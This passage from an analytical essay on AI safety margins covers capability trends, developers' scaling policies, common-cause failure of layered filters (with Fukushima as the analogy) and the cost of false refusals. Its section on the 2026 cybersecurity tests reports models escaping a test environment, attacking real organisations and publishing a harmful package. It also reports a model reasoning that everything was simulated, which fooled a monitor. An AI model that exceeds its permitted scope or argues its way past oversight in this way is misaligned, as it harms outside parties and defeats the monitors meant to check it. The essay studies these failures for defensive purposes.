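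An allowance of 5.6 months would not cover a test run on too small a token budget. AISI's result rose from 2-hour to 14-hour tasks when it used twenty times the tokens, which is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress. Testing with the named attacker's budget is cheaper than building a safeguard for an error of that size.

### How far a new model can depart from the trend

The example assumes a steady pace of gains over the six months. A developer who had relied on AISI's earlier doubling time of 8 months would have allowed for tasks 1.7 times as long instead of 2.4.

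Larger departures have happened in other technologies. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in nearly forty technological trends. It extended each past trend and measured a jump by how many years the trend would have taken to make the same progress. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead at once. One was the first atomic bomb, which multiplied the explosive energy per kilogram, and another was the transatlantic telegraph of 1858, which cut the time a message took to cross the ocean. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because somebody suspected a jump there, so jumps are rarer in technology as a whole. No developer can build in a margin for a century of progress, and the only defence against such a jump is to test every new model before people use it.

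*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower loss is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the loss of 13 models that the company has trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

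The difference affects how long a margin lasts. OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and the company expects further transformative abilities to appear at 0.70 to 0.68, though it doesn't know which abilities. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

A sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean that capability accelerated sevenfold. The ratio is high partly because earlier progress in loss was unusually slow. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models improved greatly through later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a comment on METR's analysis, gw argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training,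 then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and to a smaller extent to AI doing the research. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on the fit, and that two broad indices of capability show no matching break in trend.

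Those indices, which combine scores on many tests, moved less. METR found that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and estimated that AI's growing role in research could account for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Google DeepMind reported steady growth in its own index, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company credited that score to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

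The doubling at Anthropic may have a less dramatic explanation. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's pace of progress also roughly doubled once, in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025 and may be the same step taken later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also places an acceleration around the change to reasoning models, but finds none on one programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. Attackers have tools and unlimited attempts, so the measures that show acceleration are a better guide to what they can do.

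Both explanations imply that the pace of progress can double between two tests, so the allowance for gains in the worked margin should be 12 months of the old trend instead of six. With correlated errors, the total rises to 22 months, and the developer has to design for 27-hour tasks. A new training method changes the pace once, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could keep shortening the margin.

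Benchmarks may exaggerate both how capable models are and how fast they improve. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models complete much shorter tasks in real work than on tests, and that between June and October the length grew far more slowly at OpenAI than forecasts had implied. This is a good reason for an employer to discount the trend, but a weaker one for someone sizing a cyber safeguard, because attacks resemble test tasks more than office work does. An attack has a clear goal, and the attacker can see at once whether it has worked.

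Single skills can also jump much further than the indices. Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits in the Firefox experiment, where Opus 4.6 had built two. If exploits had been doubling every 4.7 months, that 90-fold rise would equal about 30 months of progress, more than any margin worked out above. But nobody had a trend for exploits, and the count makes the change in underlying skill look larger than it was. For example, if an exploit took 20 steps in a row, a model that got each step right 80% of the time would finish about 1% of its attempts, and one that got each step right 95% of the time would finish about 36%.

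A developer who records only finished exploits will see almost none until shortly before the jump. The success rate at each step would have given an earlier warning, because 80% is clearly too close to success to be safe.

### Why extreme-value formulas do not help

Fitting a tail to past jumps in capability can't give a reliable estimate of the jump that comes once in a hundred releases. The method needs enough observations, and they must be independent and come from a stable process with a single mechanism. The record of models meets none of these conditions.

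The 13 models for which OpenAI published the loss are a long series for AI. Even if all of them counted as exceedances above a threshold, the 95% interval for the tail index would run from about −0.5 to 0.5, which covers anything from a hard upper limit to a very heavy tail. Successive models also share data, code and sometimes the same first stage of training, so they provide less information than 13 independent observations would.

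Developers also change their methods. Models trained to reason broke from the earlier pattern, much as floods from summer storms on the Ahr differed from winter floods. Unlike a river, a developer chooses what to do next. OpenAI's long flat stretch in pretraining loss reflected what the company was doing at the time, and a curve fitted to it in 2025 would have missed the drop that followed.

One advantage of this choice is that the developer knows its own plans. A planned tenfold increase in training is better evidence about the next model than any tail estimate fitted to earlier models. Under the Code, companies describe the techniques they intend to use over the next six months and how future models may differ in capability. METR has tried a similar approach from outside the companies, and its evaluation of GPT-5 also considered the risk from "near-future models", according to its *Progress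 Report June-August 2025* (2025).

Estimates also become less precise as models near the limit of a test. METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few to mark its upper limit. At the doubling time of about 3.5 months that *METR Time Horizons* reports for recent models, going from 12 hours to 66 would take almost nine months. An allowance for error that was right for an earlier model is therefore too small for one near the test's limit. METR researchers acknowledged the difficulty in the title of a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and "getting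 harder to measure".

### How developers have set their margins

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, contained an explicit buffer. It compared models by *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains in efficiency from better methods. For example, a model trained with three times the computing power and three times the efficiency has nine times the effective compute. Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase and to set its tests to trigger at least sixfold below the dangerous level. A model just below the trigger would therefore still be at least 1.5 times below the dangerous level at the next test (6 ÷ 4 = 1.5).

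If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic has used as an illustration, a sixfold buffer lasts just under ten months. If progress becomes twice as fast, so that effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, the same buffer lasts less than five months.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 and replaced it with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. It explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. At the same time it lengthened the interval for improvements made after training from three months to six, because teams had been spending their time on frequent tests instead of better ones. Both explanations are reasonable, but outsiders can't check whether an informal estimate is too small, as they could with the sixfold buffer.

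Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels and adds a margin by setting an alert threshold on test scores below each one. A model that passes the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so the company has to begin its response early. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. The method works only if the score rises gradually. With the 20-step exploit, an alert set at the point where the model finishes 10% of its attempts would have been triggered when the model was already close to reliable.

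Developers can also apply the stricter safeguards as soon as they can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. These safeguards include filters against help with biological weapons and tighter protection of the model's weights. OpenAI took the same approach that July, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

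If safeguards cost 5 million euros, and lacking them once the model has crossed the threshold would cause an expected 100 million in damage, adding them as a precaution is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model has crossed exceeds 5%. Tests don't have to show that it probably has. This method protects only against the next threshold. A developer that has already activated its strongest safeguards has nothing left to add if it can't rule out that the model has crossed the one after that.

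The latest margins are delays. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company knew the original date or can see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides which research is exempt as safety work. An outside auditor with access to the company's computing records could settle both points.

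### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy changed

A margin constrains a developer only if the developer must act when a model uses it up. Until 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, removed that language. The strongest safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic now promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models.

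Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, one of which directly concerns margins. The company had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, but found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer studies did not help much, since more powerful models were available by the time they ended. The company took the precaution each time, but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading governments and other companies to act. It also concluded that it could not reach the highest levels of security alone, and that pausing while competitors continued might leave the world less safe.

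Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI review, add a reason that outsiders may find more persuasive. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A safety margin is unreliable if the people who measure it lose money when it runs out.

Their objections are serious, though. Without the implied promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risk is unacceptable, and a report of high risk will not alarm the public as a pause would. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own without adding the new reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports, and it must get outside review only in narrow circumstances.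 Williams and Freund suggest additions that would place little burden on the company, such as a minimum budget for the safety goals or board approval before the release of very capable models.

Still, they ended up more positive than they began. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, so they doubted that the company would ever have paused. They prefer an honest account of the constraints to a promise that the company would not keep. Their judgement of the promise is fair, but the new policy has no stated margin to replace the old buffer.

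One threshold in the policy now depends on the trend. Anthropic will treat AI research as dramatically accelerated if capabilities progress, or are about to progress, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if automation is a plausible main cause. In a share-offering document in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic said it might imminently meet this condition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's investigation as showing that Anthropic had already met it. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, it may not have. A developer can therefore be unsure whether it has crossed even a numerical threshold, and the sensible response is the precaution Anthropic took in 2025.

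### When a margin runs out

In the worked example, the developer's margin covers six months of progress, so it expires after six months at the latest. If progress is faster than estimated, the margin runs out sooner, and the developer needs a signal that this has happened.

No single measure gives a reliable margin. Training compute, for example, doesn't capture improvements in method. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A rule that required a new test only above that figure would not have covered those models.

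Pretraining loss misses the later stages of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross them until people can monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply, welcomes the data but finds drawbacks in loss as a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports the comparison behind this view:

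| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the strongest of the four. Capability scores avoid this mistake, but they saturate and are available only after training. The practical answer is to use several measures and test again when any of them changes. The Code permits this, since companies can schedule light tests by time, training compute, stage of development, range of users, computing power per answer or the tools a model can use.

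A company must do a full reassessment when it has grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds. The European Commission's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, a change in how people use the model, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the reassessment, the company has to finish it before putting the new version on the market. Otherwise, the company updates its report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a better model will replace it within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed.

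The Code also has a 12-month review, which covers the company's framework, meaning its procedures and whether staff follow them. That interval would be far too long for reviewing the models. If the length of tasks they can complete doubles every 3.5 months, it grows to about 11 times as long in a year.

Unreleased models need a schedule too, since a company's own staff and software use them first. Anthropic had three such models in the second half of 2026, and the November model scored well above its best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis once it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. Because the 30 days don't start at the model's first use, a slow decision lengthens the time between first use and the published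 analysis.

A near miss can end a margin early, because the Code makes near misses and serious incidents grounds for reassessment, even when they involve another company's similar model. After AISI's test of Mythos 5, in which the model went beyond its scope, other developers with comparable models should check their own test networks. Near misses are useful warnings because they are more common than disasters. If one escape in a hundred does serious harm, a developer who waits for serious harm will, on average, have ignored 99 earlier escapes.

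Finally, a margin can lose its purpose when an open-weight model catches up. Bengio and colleagues put the lag of open models at 3 to 12 months, and Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently place Chinese models, which include many of the leading open ones, behind American ones. Guarding a closed model's weights therefore delays access to comparable capability by roughly 3 to 12 months. The Code reflects this by exempting a model from its security commitment once it is less capable than at least one model that anybody can download.

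The exemption is reasonable for a thief who wants general ability, but the comparison has to cover the dangerous skill as well as average ability. An open model could overtake a closed one in mathematics and writing and still be worse at designing a virus. The developer should also compare the two models after retraining, because a thief and a downloader can both retrain the model they get, and the open model's ability before retraining may be a poor guide to what either would end up with.

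## Building the safeguards and paying for them

A design level for an AI safeguard sets the strength of the attack, such as the 11-hour cyber tasks in the worked margin, and how often an attack of that strength may succeed. Suppose a developer decides that at most one dangerous request in a million may get a useful answer. No single filter is that reliable, so the developer has to combine several and divide the target among them. The American limits for reactors imply a similar division. If core damage may happen at most once in 10,000 years and a large early release of radioactivity at most once in 100,000, the containment around a damaged core has to hold nine times out of ten.

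The developer might use refusal training, a classifier that reads the question and another that reads the answer. If each layer misses 1% of dangerous requests and the misses are independent, all three miss the same request with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, which meets the target exactly. But some requests will get past all three layers for the same reason. For example, a request might be written in a language that hardly appears in any layer's training data.

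### One cause, three failures

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one event defeats several safeguards at once. The simplest way to calculate its effect is the *beta-factor model*, which comes from the nuclear industry. Fleming's *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974) applied it to backup equipment there. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the first guideline on modelling such failures to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

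The model splits each layer's failures into two kinds. A share β comes from a cause that all the layers have in common, and the rest are the layer's own. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page of a software manual, gives the central assumption: when the shared cause occurs, every component fails. If each of *n* layers misses a share *Q* of dangerous requests, the chance that all of them miss is then approximately

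β·Q + ((1 − β)·Q)^n

With a *Q* of 1% and a β of 10%, the shared cause lets through 0.1 × 0.01, or one request in 1,000. Separate failures of all three layers add 0.009³, or less than one in a million. The three layers together therefore let through about a thousand times as many requests as the simple multiplication gave.

| Layers that each miss 1% | Independent | 1% of misses share a cause | 10% of misses share a cause |
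|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When a tenth of the misses share a cause, a third layer adds very little protection and a fourth adds almost none. The developer would do better to make the existing layers less alike. Even to keep the combined miss rate within two in a million, no more than one in 10,000 of the misses could share a cause across three layers.

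A fairly cheap test can expose a shared cause. The tester runs the same 10,000 attacks against each layer with the other layers switched off, then counts the attacks that beat all three. Each layer should miss about 100. The expected number of overlaps is 0.01 if the layers are independent and about ten if β is 10%, so two or three overlaps are enough to reject independence. Finding none is much weaker evidence, because by the rule of three, as many as three requests in 10,000 could still get through, which is 300 times the target.

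The basic model ignores causes that defeat two layers out of three, but Rausand and Lundteigen cover more elaborate versions that include them. For AI, a bigger weakness is that the model treats the shared cause as a chance event, such as corrosion. Attackers search for shared weaknesses, and one who finds a wording that beats all the layers will use it again and tell others. A β measured on ordinary traffic is therefore probably too low for a determined attacker.

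In nuclear plants and aircraft, most common-cause failures come from mistakes in design or maintenance. Three filters that one team built from the same base model and examples share that team's blind spots, so it helps to have different people build and test them. Such outside checks appear to be rare in AI safety research. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though with so few papers the true proportion could be as high as 28%.

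### Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, had 13 emergency diesel generators to power its cooling systems if the grid failed. Eight served Units 1 to 4. If each failed independently once in 100 demands, all eight would fail together once in ten quadrillion demands. But most of the generators, and much of the switchgear that passed their power to the pumps, were in basements near the sea.

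The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), originally designed it for the highest tsunami on record at a nearby port, which an earthquake in Chile had caused in 1960. Dutch dike builders had abandoned this rule of designing for the highest level on record.

| | Height above the local reference level, metres |
|---|---|
| Design tsunami in the 1960s | 3.1 |
| Design tsunami from 2002 | 5.7 |
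| Design tsunami from 2009 | 6.1 |
| Ground on which Units 1 to 4 stood | 10 |
| TEPCO's internal estimate of 2008 | 15.7 |
| Highest water around Units 1 to 4 in 2011 | About 15.5 |

According to Greenpeace International's *Lessons from Fukushima*, a TEPCO team reported in 2007 that a tsunami of 6 metres or more had a 10% chance of occurring within 50 years. That is about a 1 in 475 chance each year, roughly 20 times the American limit for core damage. The main buildings stood higher than 6 metres, so such a wave would not necessarily have damaged a core, but it would have threatened the seawater pumps that cooled most of the generators.

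The 2008 estimate was based on an earthquake off Fukushima similar to the one that had caused a great tsunami further north in 1896. A government panel had said in 2002 that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along that stretch of the ocean trench. TEPCO's managers asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and did not build new defences in the meantime. The company gave the figure to its regulator on 7 March 2011.

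Four days later an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The reactors shut down and the generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, the largest wave flooded the site. Two air-cooled generators for Units 2 and 4 stayed dry in a separate building, but they couldn't supply power because the water had ruined their switchgear. Only one of the 13 generators, at Unit 6, kept working, and workers used it to cool Units 5 and 6. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

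People still disagree about whether TEPCO should have acted on its estimate. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's first independent commission of inquiry, called the accident "profoundly man-made", as IBTimes UK's *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds* reports. He wrote that people could and should have foreseen it. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, but in 2025 a higher court reversed the order because it did not consider the estimate reliable enough to require action.

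The legal dispute is mostly about whether a doubtful estimate justified an expensive sea wall or a shutdown. TEPCO also had cheaper options, such as watertight doors or a generator and switchgear on the hill behind the plant. These would have protected against a flood of any cause and did not depend on the exact height of the wave. Greenpeace adds that a Japanese nuclear safety agency had already calculated that a 15-metre wave would cut all power to a similar reactor behind a 13-metre breakwater.

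A higher design level also worked. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and was hit by a wave of about 13 metres, but its builders had put it on ground 14.8 metres high. The earthquake lowered the site by about a metre, leaving a margin of less than a metre.

After the accident, regulators raised design levels and stopped relying on them alone. Japan's 2013 rules require plants to prepare for a tsunami larger than any on record there, and to keep mobile power supplies and pumps in case the defences fail. An American order from 2012 requires operators to assume that every reactor on a site has lost its normal power and cooling, whatever the cause. They must keep the fuel cool with installed equipment at first, then with portable equipment kept on site, and finally with equipment brought from elsewhere.

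### Leaving time to respond

The three reactors that melted failed at different speeds. Unit 1 lost nearly all its cooling when the plant flooded, and its core began to melt within hours. At Unit 3 some batteries survived, and cooling continued for about a day and a half. At Unit 2 a pump driven by the reactor's own steam ran for almost three days. With portable pumps and a rehearsed plan, operators could have used the extra time at Units 2 and 3, but they would have had little chance of saving the core at Unit 1.

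A safeguard should therefore fail gradually once the load passes its design level, and somebody should notice while there is still time to act. Suppose the million bad outputs from the published trick in the earlier example came at a steady rate over ten days. A developer who noticed and blocked the trick within two hours would have let through about 8,000, which is less than a hundredth of the damage, even though the filter's chance of failure was the same.

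Theft of model weights is harder to slow down, since the developer can do nothing about a copy once it has been stolen. But limiting outgoing bandwidth can make the copying take longer. A one-terabyte file takes 13 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and about nine days over one limited to 10 megabits a second. Anthropic's computing clusters now apply a stricter measure and block all outgoing traffic by default, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

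### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

In 2026, AI companies had a much smaller accident of the Fukushima type. Anthropic measures how well its models can attack computers by running them in capture-the-flag exercises without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this is safe only if the test environment is sealed. The evaluators told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

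One partner company's environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the partner and Anthropic. Models broke into real organisations' systems while looking for the flag. One attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. Another published a harmful software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic eventually counted four incidents, involving four models and seven runs, the earliest in January. It found the first three only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had noticed nothing.

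The failed assumption was that the environment had no connection to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on this single layer. The other likely barrier, the model's own judgement, depended on the same assumption, because a model that believes a target is fictional has no reason to spare it. One wrong setting therefore both opened the connection and weakened the model's reason to stop.

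The false belief only partly explains the incidents. Anthropic first described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but withdrew that view in September. When researchers replayed parts of the worst case and made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replica, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

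Anthropic also checked which other safeguards would have caught the three main incidents:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that can block an action before it happens | Catch this kind of behaviour reliably |
| Cyber classifiers on a public model, Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers that check the actions of autonomous agents | Would have blocked two |
| Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the Mythos 5 case |

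The last row shows a common-cause failure between a model and its monitor. Mythos 5 argued in its reasoning that everything was simulated, and the monitor accepted the argument. Two layers that rely on the same account of events can fail together even if different teams built them. A check on the model's actions, such as whether its traffic goes to a public address, doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

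Anthropic paused its cyber tests and changed them. Before every test, its testing partners must now verify that the environment is sealed, partly by having the model try to find a way out under human supervision. Prompts now state the boundary as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a fact that may be wrong. Partners also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for one outside the test environment. During the test, a monitor checks the model's actions against the permitted scope and can end the run and alert a person. This gives people time to respond, whereas previously nobody noticed the problem for months.

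Outsiders can only partly check these accounts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that METR received wide access for an initial eight weeks of investigation. It also reports that OpenAI did not disclose a separate incident, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki and other sites, until Reuters wrote about it. Nuclear regulators in many countries pool their records of common-cause failures, and AI developers would need a similar pool before anyone could estimate a realistic β.

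### What strictness costs

Suppose a company handles a billion queries a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then blocks about a million harmless queries a day to catch at most 100 dangerous ones, so at most one in 10,000 blocked queries is dangerous. For half of the blocked queries to be dangerous, the classifier could block at most one harmless query in ten million.

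People cannot sort the flags by hand. At a minute each, a million flags would take about 2,100 reviewers a full eight-hour day, and reviewers who see almost nothing but false alarms learn to dismiss the real ones. Something like this happened when Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training environments. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

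Still, the filter may be worth using. If each wrongly blocked query costs its user 10 cents in time and annoyance, the total is 100,000 euros a day, or 1,000 euros for each dangerous query. If a disaster would cost 100 billion euros, the filter is worth that cost when more than one in 100 million of the dangerous queries would have led to the disaster. Van Dantzig weighed the cost of building dikes against expected flood damage in the same way.

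Anthropic has published figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen questions and answers for help with weapons. A 2025 paper reported that they raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. A redesigned version from early 2026 refused 0.05% of traffic and added about 1% to computing costs.

| | Share of traffic refused | Refusals in a billion queries | Added computing cost |
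|---|---|---|---|
| Invented classifier | 0.1% | 1 million | Not specified |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 0.38% more than before | 3.8 million more | 23.7% |
| Redesigned version, 2026 | 0.05% | 500,000 | About 1% |

The redesign sharply reduced both drawbacks of strictness within a year, so they are partly an engineering problem. At the 2026 rate, though, a company with a billion queries a day would still refuse about 5,000 for each of the 100 dangerous ones. Nearly all of those refusals must be mistakes, because so few queries are dangerous.

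### Three ways to lower the price

A developer can reduce wrong refusals by applying the filter to fewer subjects. If 1% of a billion daily queries concern biology or chemistry, and the filter ignores the rest, an error rate of 0.1% means 10,000 wrong refusals a day instead of a million. The reduction is this large only if the errors were spread evenly across all queries, and a filter for dangerous biology probably makes most of its mistakes on harmless biology. If all million wrong refusals already fell on the ten million biology and chemistry queries, narrowing the filter would not reduce them, and one in ten of those queries would still be wrongly refused. A developer should therefore report the error rate among people who work in fields close to the dangerous subject as well as the overall rate. Companies that sign the European Commission's code accept that they should try to reduce biological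 risk without unduly harming medical uses, and that this precision takes more work than a blunt filter.

Staged checks reduce the cost more directly, and the 2026 version of Anthropic's classifiers uses them. A cheap check screens every query, and a more expensive one examines only those the first flags. Suppose the cheap check catches 99 of the 100 dangerous queries but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, or ten million. If the expensive check wrongly flags 0.1% of those, and its mistakes are independent of the cheap check's, only 10,000 harmless queries are blocked, and it still catches about 98 of the dangerous ones. Even if the expensive check costs 50 times as much per query, running it on 1% of the traffic adds only half the cost of the cheap check.

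This calculation also fails when both checks raise false alarms for the same reason. If the second check also wrongly flags a tenth of the first check's false alarms, for example because both react to the word "anthrax" in a history essay, a million harmless queries are still blocked. The two stages have to judge different things, such as the topic in the first and how useful the answer would be to an attacker in the second.

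Anthropic used a staged check to search for further test incidents. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. Reviewing every transcript this way would have taken about 50 times as much work. However, Claude's review could not catch anything that the first scan missed.

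Developers can also reserve the most expensive safeguards for the most dangerous work. The essay *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* starts from the calculation that if a measure makes an action 100 times as expensive but applies to only one action in 1,000, it adds about 10% to the total cost. This approach works only if developers can identify the right actions. That is feasible for a company's own AI agents, since the company knows which of them can change a production database or take part in training the next model. It can also arrange its work so that few of them can, much as a firm gives only a few employees direct access to its bank account. An attacker's requests are harder to identify, because the attacker can split them into harmless-looking pieces.

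Finally, a company can exempt trusted users from the filter. Anthropic's plans for guarding against biological and chemical weapons include such exemptions, which can spare a vaccine laboratory most refusals. If a few thousand laboratories account for most of the wrongly blocked biology questions, vetting them costs far less than building a perfect classifier.

But an exemption removes a layer of protection for the users whose accounts are most worth stealing. The test incidents of 2026 also happened in an exempted setting, where the testers had a legitimate reason to run models without filters and nobody had put anything in their place. Exempted users should therefore get other safeguards, such as a separate login device, a limit on volume and closer monitoring. Anthropic now plans similar rules for partners who use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards.

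### When attackers can go elsewhere

Strict safeguards at one company may send attackers to another. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, each stopping half of all dangerous requests, and 100 attackers start with the first. Fifty succeed there. If 80% of the rest try the second company, another 20 succeed, for a total of 70. If the first company improves its filter until it stops 99.9%, almost nobody succeeds there, but about 80 attackers move on and about 40 of them succeed.

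The better filter has prevented 30 of the 70 successes, but it would have prevented nearly all of them if attackers had nowhere else to go. If the second company then raised its own filter from 50% to 90%, successes would fall from 40 to 8. The next improvement would prevent the most successes at the weaker company, which the stricter one doesn't control.

Anthropic separates its own plans from what it recommends to the whole industry because the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. It promises to follow certain stricter recommendations if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the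 same.

Strict safeguards take up staff time as well as losing customers. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new features and froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of those environments. A rival that skipped this work would have gained time, at least until problems in its own systems slowed it down.

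The argument is strong for safeguards that cost a great deal or stop a company from releasing a model at all, as security at RAND's level 4 might, but weak for a classifier that adds 1% to computing costs. It has little bearing on accidents like the test incidents, because they involve no attacker who could switch to another company. Every company can also make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them improves. Conditional promises can break this deadlock only if outsiders can verify who is keeping them, which is why Anthropic wants a lawful and verifiable mechanism for the whole industry.

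An attacker blocked from one of the strongest models may have no equally capable alternative for some months. To judge how much its safeguards achieve, a developer can estimate what share of blocked attackers could get the same help elsewhere. It should repeat the estimate whenever a rival releases a comparable model.

### Ordinary harms

Planning for catastrophes can also draw money and attention away from everyday harm. Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, says AI companies have been surprisingly diligent in mapping some risks and asks how they choose which ones to prioritise. Such choices can leave out problems like the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, which no threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks would have caught.

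Anthropic replies that its scaling policy deliberately covers only catastrophic risks, and that its usage policy and research on social effects deal with the rest. This division is fair if someone funds both kinds of work. Catastrophic thresholds come with published reports and deadlines, so a manager who has to cut something will probably cut the work that has neither. Ordinary harms therefore need their own budget and published figures. They are frequent enough to count, so it makes sense to plan for the average loss.

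Some safeguards protect against both attacks and everyday harms. A monitor that spots an agent working outside its permitted scope can stop an attack and can also keep the agent from deleting a customer's files. A filter for virus research addresses only the first kind of harm and would not help a lonely teenager.

### Resilience outside the company

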